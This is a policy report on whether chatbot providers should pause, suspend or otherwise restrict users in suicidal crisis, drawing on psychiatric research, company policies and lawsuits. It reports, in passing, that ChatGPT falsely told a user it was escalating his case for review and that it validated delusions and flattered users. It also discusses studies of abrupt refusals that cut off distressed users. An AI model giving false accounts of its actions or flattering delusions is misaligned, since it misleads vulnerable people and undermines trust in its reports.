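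The French directives didn't clearly keep people out of hospital. About 36% of the directive group were admitted at least once, voluntarily or not, compared with 40% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. All 79 control patients who were admitted had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the directive group had only voluntary ones. Some people who would otherwise have been forced into hospital seem to have agreed to go.

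*Advance decision-making in mental health*, an article on reforming the law in England and Wales, attributes the difference between the two English trials to the clinicians. In the first trial, a senior nurse whom most of the teams already knew helped patients write the plans. In CRIMSON, where the plans didn't work, the helpers were more junior and the teams didn't know them. Some sites never carried out the plans properly, and staff often wrote them in routine meetings that took little account of what patients wanted. In France, where the plans did work, the helpers were independent of the treating staff and could support patients when they shared their directives with a psychiatrist.

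The French patients were also at much higher risk, so there were more compulsory admissions to prevent. The results differ less than they first appear to. CRIMSON's best estimate is close to no effect, but its confidence interval includes a reduction in the odds of compulsory admission as large as the one in France.

It is also unclear how much of the French benefit came from the document itself. Only 55% of the patients offered help completed a directive, and only 29 people used one in a crisis. Clinicians followed it in 22 of those cases. The conversations with a peer worker may have helped people who never used their directives.

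The man who writes about suicide at night might have filled in a settings page months earlier, naming his sister and asking for a calmer model after midnight. His choices would help only if the software acted on them and his sister knew what he wanted. Many users would never fill in the page, and having someone help them do so might matter more than the form's design.

### Removing guns, gambling and games

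Compulsion has clearer benefits when it removes something unusually deadly. In 2017, the sociologist Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied 762 people whose guns police had removed under Connecticut's law. Using death records, they found that 21 later died by suicide. Most suicide attempts with a gun are fatal and most overdoses are not. The researchers used this difference to estimate how many attempts the group had made, and how many more people would have died if they had kept their guns. They concluded that the law prevented roughly one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals.

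That is a large effect, but it depends on an assumption about how many people would have used a gun, and there was no comparison group of people who kept their weapons. In 2018, the psychologists Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen compared states instead. They found that gun suicides in Indiana fell by 7.5% in the ten years after the state passed a similar law, and that total suicides fell too. In Connecticut, gun suicides also fell, but suicides by other methods rose enough to offset the reduction.

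Substitution is a greater problem for chatbots than for guns. Someone who loses a gun usually has only less lethal methods left, whereas a user who loses a careful chatbot may move to a companion app that is more likely to encourage suicide. The gun studies best support restrictions comparable to removing a gun, such as preventing a chatbot from describing suicide methods.

People who bar themselves from gambling often say it helped. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) followed 161 gamblers in Quebec for up to two years after they excluded themselves from casinos. The gamblers reported weaker urges and more control over their gambling. But many dropped out of the study, and it had no control group. People tend to exclude themselves when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. The gamblers had also chosen the ban, so their experience is poor evidence about bans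 that a company imposes.

Forced breaks may even increase the urge to continue. In a 2016 experiment, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had 141 university students play simulated blackjack. Some had to stop for three or eight minutes, while others had no break. The breaks increased the students' craving to play, especially the longer one. The students were not problem gamblers, and blackjack is very different from a suicidal crisis, but the result is a reason to doubt that interruptions calm people down. If a provider stops the woman with the AI companion in mid-conversation, she might want to return more.

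**Online games.** In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day and three hours on public holidays, according to De Montfort University's *Groundbreaking big data research challenges effectiveness of gaming bans*. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule and did not find the fall in heavy play that the government wanted. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the rule took effect, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week. The researchers did not count this as a meaningful increase because they had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than a doubling.

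The data didn't show players' ages, so a reduction among children could be hidden by the play of adults, who weren't subject to the limit. The data also came from about 2.4 billion player profiles, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*. That is more than China's population, so many players must have had several profiles. A child who reached the limit in one game and moved to another might appear as a new player.

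The same thing could happen if one provider limited companion chats to three hours. Its records would show a fall in use even if the woman spent her remaining two hours with a competitor. A real fall in her total hours wouldn't show that she was better off either. That depends on whether she sleeps more, sees her friends or feels less lonely.

### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

The case for a short pause depends on the worst moment passing quickly. In the best-known study, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital within days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide on that occasion and attempting it. In an earlier American study of 153 young people who had survived nearly lethal attempts, about a quarter said they had made the attempt less than five minutes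 after deciding to.

These numbers show how quickly some people act, but not that the danger is over after ten minutes. Neither study included people who thought of suicide but didn't act, so neither can show how long suicidal moments usually last. They also didn't include anyone who died. Deisenhammer and colleagues found that patients who had taken longer to act had a stronger intent to die, which suggests that studying only survivors may make suicide look more impulsive than it is.

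These answers also depend on memory, and someone asked about an attempt afterwards may be exhausted, ashamed or still affected by an overdose. Patients may also disagree about when a thought began. A person who has considered suicide for years could reasonably answer "ten minutes" or "since I was nineteen".

Researchers have since reduced their reliance on memory by questioning people repeatedly on their phones. Daniel Coppersmith and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected more than 20,000 responses, at times asking questions every ten minutes for an hour. Episodes of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, though this varied a lot from person to person. The intention to act faded sooner than the wish to die. But people may stop answering when they feel worst, which would leave gaps in the data.

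If these averages apply to chatbot users, a twenty-minute pause would often end during the crisis, and a month's suspension would continue long after it. Protection that lasted the rest of the night would fit the evidence better, and a more careful model could provide it while continuing to talk with the user.

Waiting is most useful when something keeps the person away from the means of suicide. In 1978, Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Police had physically removed them from the bridge and often taken them to a hospital, so the result supports delaying a suicidal act but is only weak evidence for delaying a conversation.

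### When fear of compulsion leads to silence

The threat of compulsion can also affect people who are never subjected to it. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. Because the study included only people who had hidden suicidal thoughts, it can't show how common such concealment is. *Fear, Force, and Inequality* (Sears, 2026), published on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports new research on veterans that also links fear of hospitalisation to silence.

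Actual coercion may have similar effects. Emanuel and colleagues cite research by Jordan and McNiel, who found that patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. More desperate patients may also be more likely to feel coerced, so coercion may not be the cause. In Allegheny County, detained patients did not use outpatient care less afterwards, which is some evidence that detention doesn't drive people away from treatment altogether. However, patients can attend appointments without disclosing suicidal thoughts.

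Most of the compulsion studies described here would miss this harm. The Allegheny researchers compared people whom a doctor had already evaluated, and OCTET compared patients who were already in hospital. Neither could count people who stayed at home and told nobody because they feared being locked up. For a chatbot provider, the users who stay silent could far outnumber those it restricts. If it suspends 1,000 users and another 20,000 learn from news stories to stop mentioning suicide, the effect on the 20,000 may matter more, even if every suspension was justified.

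After the provider introduced suspensions, fewer users would write about suicide, and the company might wrongly conclude from its own data that fewer were suicidal. Explaining exactly what does and doesn't trigger a restriction might make users less afraid, but it would also tell them which words to avoid.

### What a trial with chatbot users would measure

There seems to be no published randomised trial of pausing or suspending chatbot access for users in a suicidal crisis. A trial of pauses should be easier to justify than a trial of detention, because a short break in a conversation restricts a person much less.

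A provider could ask adult users, when they were not in crisis, whether they would take part in a trial. If a participant later wrote about suicide, the software would randomly assign that person to one of two groups. One group would continue talking to a carefully tested model that offered a crisis line and asked about immediate danger. The other would get the same messages and then a twenty-minute pause. The groups should otherwise be treated the same, because a pause would look good compared with a chatbot that encouraged suicide, even if making the chatbot safer would have worked better.

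The main outcome should be suicide attempts, measured through hospital records and follow-up interviews. The researchers should also ask participants how distressed they felt an hour later and the next day, whether they contacted anyone, and whether they moved to another chatbot. They should ask users flagged by mistake what problems the pause caused them. Counting later messages about suicide would not be enough, because fewer messages could mean either that people felt better or that they had learned to hide suicidal thoughts. Only confidential interviews outside the chatbot could distinguish the two.

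Such a trial would have to be large. Among the high-risk outpatients described earlier, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days. If participants did so at the same rate without a pause, and a pause reduced that rate by a fifth, researchers would need about 12,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. To detect the same proportional reduction in deaths, from the outpatients' rate of 0.26%, they would need about 270,000. Few hospitals could recruit even the smaller number, but the provider of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably could. An independent committee should monitor the results during the trial and stop it if either group is clearly doing worse.

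Assigning pauses to individual users would not show whether the policy makes other users afraid to disclose suicidal thoughts. To test that, the provider could introduce pauses one region at a time, in random order, and announce the policy in each. Researchers would then survey a sample of all users in every region, asking whether they had had suicidal thoughts and whether they had hidden them from the chatbot.

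Suspensions are harder to randomise, because a reviewer who believes a user is in danger may be unwilling to leave the decision to chance. Researchers could use the Allegheny method instead. If a provider sent each flagged conversation to whichever reviewer was free, some users would happen to get a reviewer who suspended people readily, and others a more reluctant one. Researchers could compare what happened to the two groups, provided they could find out how users were doing after losing their accounts. As in Pittsburgh, the results would apply only to users about whom the reviewers disagreed.

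## What AI services do now and how users respond to losing access

AI companies already restrict users, without waiting for trials. OpenAI warns, suspends and bans people for misuse, and offers extra support to people in distress. Other providers have different rules for when to restrict access. Several companies have also removed a chatbot, or part of one, for all users, and the users' reactions give some idea of what losing access is like.

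### OpenAI's warnings, suspensions and bans

If OpenAI thinks someone is misusing its service, it may email a warning asking the user to change what they are doing, sometimes by a deadline. It can also close the account or impose a "temporary safety suspension". According to OpenAI's help pages, such a suspension limits access for a period and doesn't by itself mean the account is permanently closed.

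A user who wants to appeal follows a link in the email. If he can't access his email, he can fill in a form, and if he never received the email, he has to contact customer support. A developer who wants to get back to work may manage this, but it is a lot to ask of someone in a suicidal crisis.

OpenAI describes temporary safety suspensions in the same help article as warnings about misuse, so it is unclear whether they are meant to protect the person suspended. However, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) reserved the right to withhold access where the company reasonably believed this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. That would cover locking out a suicidal user for his own sake. The clause did not specify how likely or serious the harm had to be, or how long he could be kept out. A revised version took effect on 20 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *November 2026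 Usage Policies update* (2026), it clarified the protections for children and teenagers and the requirements for high-stakes uses.

The 2025 policies also prohibited using ChatGPT to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. A man who writes that he wants to die is doing neither. But OpenAI's list of common reasons for deactivating accounts shortens this rule to "violence and self-harm", so he could easily think his own messages break it. OpenAI could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that users may talk about their own suicidal thoughts.

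In July 2026, OpenAI said it would start telling parents when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, if their accounts are linked (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). These notices concern danger to other people and are separate from self-harm alerts, which parents can receive while the teenager continues to use ChatGPT.

### Trusted Contact

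Since May 2026, adults have been able to arrange a similar alert for themselves. OpenAI describes how Trusted Contact works:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. Software flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
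4. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages him to get in touch himself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, by text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert advice. It contains no details from the chat.

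Trusted Contact adds support without restricting access, so the man who writes twice that he wants to die could keep talking to ChatGPT throughout. He does give up some privacy, and if the reviewers mistake his novel for his own feelings, his sister gets a frightening message for no reason. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through.

Telling the user first is fair to him and lets him speak to his sister before the company does. It may also let him stop the company's message, since users can remove their contact at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether removing the contact after the warning would cancel the message. If it would, Trusted Contact is much weaker than a Ulysses contract but easier to justify, because nobody holds him to an earlier decision.

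Judging by the phone surveys described earlier, an hour is probably fast enough for many crises, but it is too slow for someone who acts within minutes. Only ChatGPT's immediate reply could help that person.

The feature also does nothing for users who haven't set it up. Even with a peer worker's help, many of the French psychiatric patients never completed an advance directive, and a settings page that people must find for themselves probably has a lower completion rate. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might not want to nominate anyone.

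### Other providers

Anthropic's protocol for Claude also focuses on support. Its crisis banner appears when users may be suicidal, ask how to help a friend, or discuss fiction with suicide as a major theme. The company knowingly shows the banner to many users who are in no danger, which is reasonable because it inconveniences them very little. Anthropic designed Claude to remain supportive after the banner appears, because crisis intervention depends partly on making people feel heard and less isolated. If the company learns about a user in another way, such as a report from someone else, its staff assess how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. The protocol doesn't mention suspending users at risk.

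Google has taken the stricter approach described at the start, in which Gemini stops the conversation. Meta has mainly restricted teenagers. In August 2025, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version, but let them keep using its general assistant.

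The three companies have made different guesses about what helps a suicidal adult. Claude could therefore show him a banner and continue the conversation, ChatGPT could do the same and also message his sister, and Gemini could stop replying.

### Whether human review can keep up

OpenAI can keep its promise that a person will check every Trusted Contact message only if it has enough staff. The team that reads disturbing chats is already overstretched. One member, Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center.

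Reviewing all of the 11 million weekly alarms estimated earlier would take about 16,000 people, each working 35 hours a week and spending three minutes per alarm. Trusted Contact is more manageable because reviewers check only users who have nominated someone. If 1% of users did so and triggered alarms no more often than others, about 160 reviewers could do the work. These users might well trigger more alarms, though, since people who have had a crisis before have the most reason to sign up. The company would also need reviewers at all hours who could read the user's language.

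Users may believe that somebody has read a flagged conversation when nobody has. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review.

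A similar false promise could be deadly in a suicidal crisis, because the user might wait for help that isn't coming. Unless the case has gone to a reviewer, ChatGPT should not tell a user that OpenAI may notify his contact. Because the tools flagged the chatbot's messages, OpenAI could also have changed how ChatGPT answered Brooks without restricting his account.

### Complaints about closed accounts

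In early November 2026, several ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts, some without notice. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to protect the users from themselves, but a user it suspended for their own safety might have to rely on the same appeals process.

*ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of users including subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI told one user that his account was linked to another it had closed. He denied ever having had another account, and the company rejected his appeal about an hour after he sent it. Another user lost notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not explained the closures or said how many people they affected, and it was unclear whether they were mistakes or were connected.

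Others had described similar experiences on OpenAI's forum earlier in the year. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI had cut off his organisation in March without naming the rule he had broken. He answered all of an AI support agent's questions, but the company rejected his appeal within 24 hours and told him it would not consider another. In *Account Deactivated*, another user reported losing an account in July and getting a rejection without an explanation.

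These complaints can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes. People whose appeals succeed have little reason to post about them, and people who did break the rules may leave that out. A quick rejection can be correct, since a reviewer may need only a few minutes to confirm that an account has been sending spam. But an hour is probably too short to decide whether a suicidal man should get his account back, because the reviewer would need to know how he is now, which the old chat log can't show.

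OpenAI may also restore an account that should have stayed closed, which is an issue in the lawsuit *Doe v. OpenAI*.

### Companions that changed or disappeared

In February 2023, Luka, the owner of the companion app Replika, blocked sexual conversations between users and their chatbots. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Users kept their accounts, their companions' names and their chat histories, but many felt that their companion had turned cold or become someone else. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide helplines. The next month, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

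Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer behaviour at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues compared posts on the forum from before and after the change. The later posts were more negative and mentioned mental health more often. Users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn the old one and value the new version less. People who post on a forum are probably more attached than most, so the posts can't show how many users were distressed or how long the distress lasted. But they support the earlier doubt about ranking restrictions from mild to severe, because losing one feature seemed to some users like losing the companion altogether.

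Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate about its shutdown in September 2023. Some were indifferent, some grieved as if a person had died, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the survey shows the range of reactions but not how common each one was. The attempts to recreate companions suggest that closing a user's account may not end the user's relationship with the companion.

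Users can also become attached to apps that weren't designed for attachment. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to ChatGPT's new voice mode so they could look for problems. Some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days in response. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some posters had built their work around the model, while others described it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

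OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and the percentage was low partly because free users couldn't select the model.

None of these companies was responding to danger to a particular user, so the episodes are only partly comparable to a protective restriction. They also can't show whether users were worse off in the long run. Users may grieve for a companion that was bad for them, and critics had accused GPT-4o of flattering users and agreeing with their delusions. But a provider should expect some distress when it takes away a chatbot that a user is attached to, and that distress could be especially dangerous if the user is already suicidal.

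### Character.AI's restriction on minors

Character.AI withdrew access more gradually. On 29 October 2025, after lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died by suicide or come to harm, the company said it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours of these chats a day and said it would reduce the limit over the following weeks. They could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company estimated that minors made up less than 10% of its users.

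The rule also affected some adults. The company used software to estimate users' ages, and adults the software mistook for teenagers had to prove their age to keep chatting.

Unlike Replika's sudden change, the four weeks' notice gave teenagers time to say goodbye to a character, tell a parent, or find something else to do in the evening. It is less clear whether the shrinking limit helped in the way that gradually reducing some medicines helps patients avoid withdrawal symptoms. A month of shorter conversations could help a teenager get used to being without a character, or it could prolong the dread of losing it. To find out, Character.AI could have randomly assigned some teenagers to a slower schedule and asked all of them about their mood, their sleep and whether they had moved to another app.

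A similar schedule could work for the woman with the AI companion if her provider decided to withdraw it. A schedule would make no sense in a suicidal crisis, when a provider has to stop harmful replies at once.

### Abrupt refusals

Mental health counsellors treat ending therapy without a transition as abandonment. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot can do something similar when a safety rule suddenly stops an emotional conversation. They call the result "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They think the user may feel ashamed or rejected and become less willing to ask for help elsewhere.

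As an alternative, Ni and Yang propose a Compassionate Completion Standard. Before anything goes wrong, the chatbot explains what its safety rules cover. If it later detects a risk, it keeps talking, acknowledges the user's distress, and explains in plain language which rule applies. It then offers two to four safe options, such as a breathing exercise, a draft message to a friend, or a plan for calling a helpline. It tells the user that the limit comes from its design and not from anything he did. Before finishing, it helps him plan the next step, checks that the plan suits him, and says that he can come back.

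This is a proposal, and the evidence for the harm is thin. Ni and Yang rely mainly on counselling theory and one anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The person who wrote it had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, which left them distressed and isolated. Abrupt refusals may also have become rarer, since most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested kept offering to talk, though they did not test the consumer apps.

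Parts of the standard are sensible even without a trial. A provider that has to stop a conversation can easily explain why and make clear that the user has done nothing wrong. Other parts could backfire. One of the sample replies suggests taking a step together "within what's safe for both of us", as though the chatbot were also at risk. This might make someone who already treats the chatbot as his only friend more attached to it. Explaining the safety rules early is honest, but it may lead some users to hide their suicidal thoughts.

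A provider could test the standard fairly easily. In conversations it has already decided to stop, it could randomly give users either a short message with a helpline or the longer transition, then ask how they felt and whether they had contacted anyone. This would measure the effect of how a conversation ends separately from whether it should end.

### What users say about dependence and limits

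Some users become distressed when a chatbot is unavailable for reasons that have nothing to do with their safety. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, then looked more closely at 3,850 in which the user showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude. Some of these users worried about reaching their message limit or losing a conversation. In roughly a quarter of these 3,850 conversations, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, because friends, family or professionals were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the other users had some support, but with gaps.

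In another 4,150 conversations, users showed moderate or severe emotional attachment. The software's summary of one group describes people who kept "memory files" with their companion's name, anniversaries and shared history so they could restore the companion in a new conversation. Someone who prepares this way for an ordinary message limit would probably take a suspension very hard.

The study has important limits. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, saw summaries written by a language model, which were not always accurate. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell what happened to users after they ran out of messages. They found that some users worried about losing Claude, but whether losing it harms users is still a guess.

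Users' approval is also an unreliable guide to what is good for them. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were more positive than average when Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs or made value judgments or decisions for them. A provider that restricted only the conversations people disliked would miss many of the harmful ones.

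Most people who feel dependent on chatbots may cope fairly well without them. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 online who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent. At least half of these 74 gave the lowest possible rating when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access. One wrote of feeling "slightly distressed" when a chatbot wasn't available, and another felt almost helpless when facing a new kind of problem without a chatbot.

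These participants were imagining a loss, and people often misjudge how they would feel. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so their answers are weak evidence of how the woman with the AI companion would react. Most wanted help with work, study and decisions, and for users like them the main harm from a suspension might be a missed deadline.

The questionnaire also raises doubts about limits on session length. People who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but their sessions did not differ significantly in length. Laws in some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. A rule like that would miss someone who asks a chatbot about every small decision but never talks to it for long. Milton and colleagues don't think their results justify changing policy yet, because their sample was not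 representative and participants reported their own use.

Some people with cognitive impairment already face the kinds of restrictions a cautious provider might choose. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over who used chatbots and health apps. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on family members or doctors for the other 14. Some systems cut long conversations short or told users to do something else. Others required a relative's approval for certain actions. One man could not change the time of a reminder until the app recognised a second person's face.

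Nearly all the participants with mild impairment had some problem with such restrictions. One man objected that he could make some decisions himself but the system kept sending him to his family. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman complained that the safeguards split tasks she could do alone into many steps and forced her to involve other people. Some reactions were more positive. A man whose doctor had thought him addicted to the internet joked that his new chatbot pushed him away. One of the doctors wanted chatbots to do that, to protect patients' fragile relationships.

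For people with severe impairment, Meng and colleagues spoke only to caregivers, who often operated the apps for them. These users hardly seemed to object to restrictions, perhaps because they were content, or perhaps because they could not recognise a restriction or complain about it. One man with moderate impairment said the limited information now suited him, though it would have angered him before his illness. His account is much better evidence that a restriction is acceptable than a caregiver's report that a patient never complains.

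## Court cases and bills on cutting users off from chatbots

Courts and legislatures have started to decide when a company must stop someone from using its chatbot. In one California lawsuit, a woman objects that OpenAI restored a dangerous man's account. In other lawsuits, families object that a chatbot kept talking to a relative who was about to die. California's legislature has considered a bill that would end the conversation after a second crisis message.

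### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), written by her lawyers at Edelson PC, gives only her side. She had not seen the man's chat logs and relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of the chats, and emails to and from OpenAI on which he had copied her.

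The complaint describes a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced, after months of heavy use, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025, she urged him to see a mental health professional. He answered that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity". He also allegedly used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

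On about 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account after its automated system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed immediately, and later that day the company told him it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no more appeals. The next day, it wrote that it had closed the account incorrectly, apologised for the inconvenience and restored his access. According to the complaint, a member of OpenAI's safety team made the decision to reverse the closure, but the emails it quotes don't show who made that decision or why.

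OpenAI may have been right that the flag was a mistake. The complaint describes delusion and harassment before that date, not weapons. It says the reviewer restored an account containing chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but the screenshot showing those titles dates from about 25 September, four weeks later. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The complaint supports this reading, since it lists a file of the man's about that theory.

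After getting his account back, the man demanded that OpenAI also restore his paid subscription, and sent a link to one of the reports about his ex-girlfriend. Staff told him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them.

On 13 November, the woman reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks, he allegedly left threatening voicemails and sent her and her family a death threat that he had encoded with ChatGPT.

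Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him committed to a mental health facility. On 8 April, the court ordered his release because the state had not moved him there in time.

OpenAI then suspended the account. It said it did so on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim seems to conflict with its reply to the woman in November. Her lawyers say OpenAI agreed to the suspension only after they told it they were going to court.

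On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction. He also told the company to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers by 17 April. The outcome of the May hearing seems not to have been reported.

### The user nobody heard

Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the judge to go well beyond a suspension by barring the man from every OpenAI product and making the company check for new accounts, tell the woman if he tried to return, and warn anyone else his chats showed to be in danger. Her lawyers argued that a voluntary suspension was worth little because OpenAI had already cut off his access once and then restored it.

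Her main legal claim was negligence. Under California law, people must not expose someone to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. She argued that OpenAI had exposed her to such a risk by designing a chatbot that validated delusions and by failing to warn anyone about him. According to a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the company restored his access after its own systems had flagged him as dangerous, and then ignored her report.

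A Californian judge considering a temporary order weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether she would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. The comparison of harms strongly favoured the woman, because she had received death threats and OpenAI stood to lose one subscriber. But the user who would lose access was not a party to the case, so his loss had no obvious place in the comparison, and nobody heard his side before the judge ruled.

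OpenAI did raise the man's right to free speech. According to Volokh's research assistant, who followed the hearing, the company relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law barring registered sex offenders from many social media sites. OpenAI argued that barring the man from using ChatGPT for any purpose, including looking up information, would likewise be far too broad.

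Volokh agrees that the order raises serious free-speech concerns. OpenAI could have cut the man off on its own without any constitutional problem, he writes, but a court that orders it to do so is using state power. A state can restrict the speech of people it has jailed or committed. Volokh doubts that a court can impose such a restriction through an emergency order in someone else's lawsuit, without hearing the person affected. He accepts that some emergency orders of this kind might be justified, and asks whether a court could also cut someone off from Gmail.

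*Packingham* is only partly comparable to Kahn's order. North Carolina's law covered a whole class of people and much of the internet, while the order concerned one man and one company's service for about three weeks, and he could still use other chatbots. However, the people covered by North Carolina's law had criminal convictions, while this man's charges, according to the woman's lawyers, had ended without a trial.

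A company is also an unreliable defender of a user's rights. OpenAI had already suspended the man and was defending itself against his alleged victim, so it had little reason to fight hard for his access. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the owner of Character.AI raise its users' free-speech rights in a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, though she wasn't ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A court could better protect the absent user by having the provider email him the order, the reasons for it and the date of the next hearing. If he were too ill to respond, as this man may have been, someone else would have to speak for him.

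### What carries over to users who endanger themselves

Kahn's order doesn't show that a court would, or should, keep a suicidal man out of his account. The woman asked for protection from someone else, and even Mill would allow a restriction for that purpose. If a sister asked for the same order to protect her brother from himself, the judge would have to consider whether it would leave him better off, which hardly mattered in *Doe*.

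The failures in OpenAI's procedure are more relevant. If the emails are genuine, OpenAI reached opposite decisions in two reviews within about a day and gave no reasons for either. The appeal also seems to have concerned only the weapons flag. A reviewer who correctly decided that the man was not planning mass murder could have restored his account without noticing that he was severely deluded. The same could happen after a provider closes a suicidal user's account for breaking its self-harm policy.

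The apology may have done harm too. The woman's lawyers argue that it confirmed the man's belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. A company that has made a mistake should admit it, but OpenAI could also have said it was still concerned about him and stopped ChatGPT from endorsing his theories.

Her report shows why a provider needs a way to hear from people outside the conversation. She knew that he was stalking her, which OpenAI's software might not have been able to detect. Relatives may also know that a user has stopped taking his medication. But a stalker could report his victim as suicidal to get her account closed, so a provider should look into an outside report, with the user's input, before imposing a lasting restriction.

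### Tumbler Ridge and second accounts

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but she opened another. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered the second account only after police released her name.

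In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it already had a system for detecting people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violence, and promised to improve it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town because the company had not told the police about the banned account.

The case shows that a ban can fail even when a company wants to keep someone out. A suicidal user could return just as easily with a new account, and the provider might then know less about him than before. If the chatbot's notes about his earlier crises are attached to the old account, the new one starts without them, and his next message about a crisis would look like his first.

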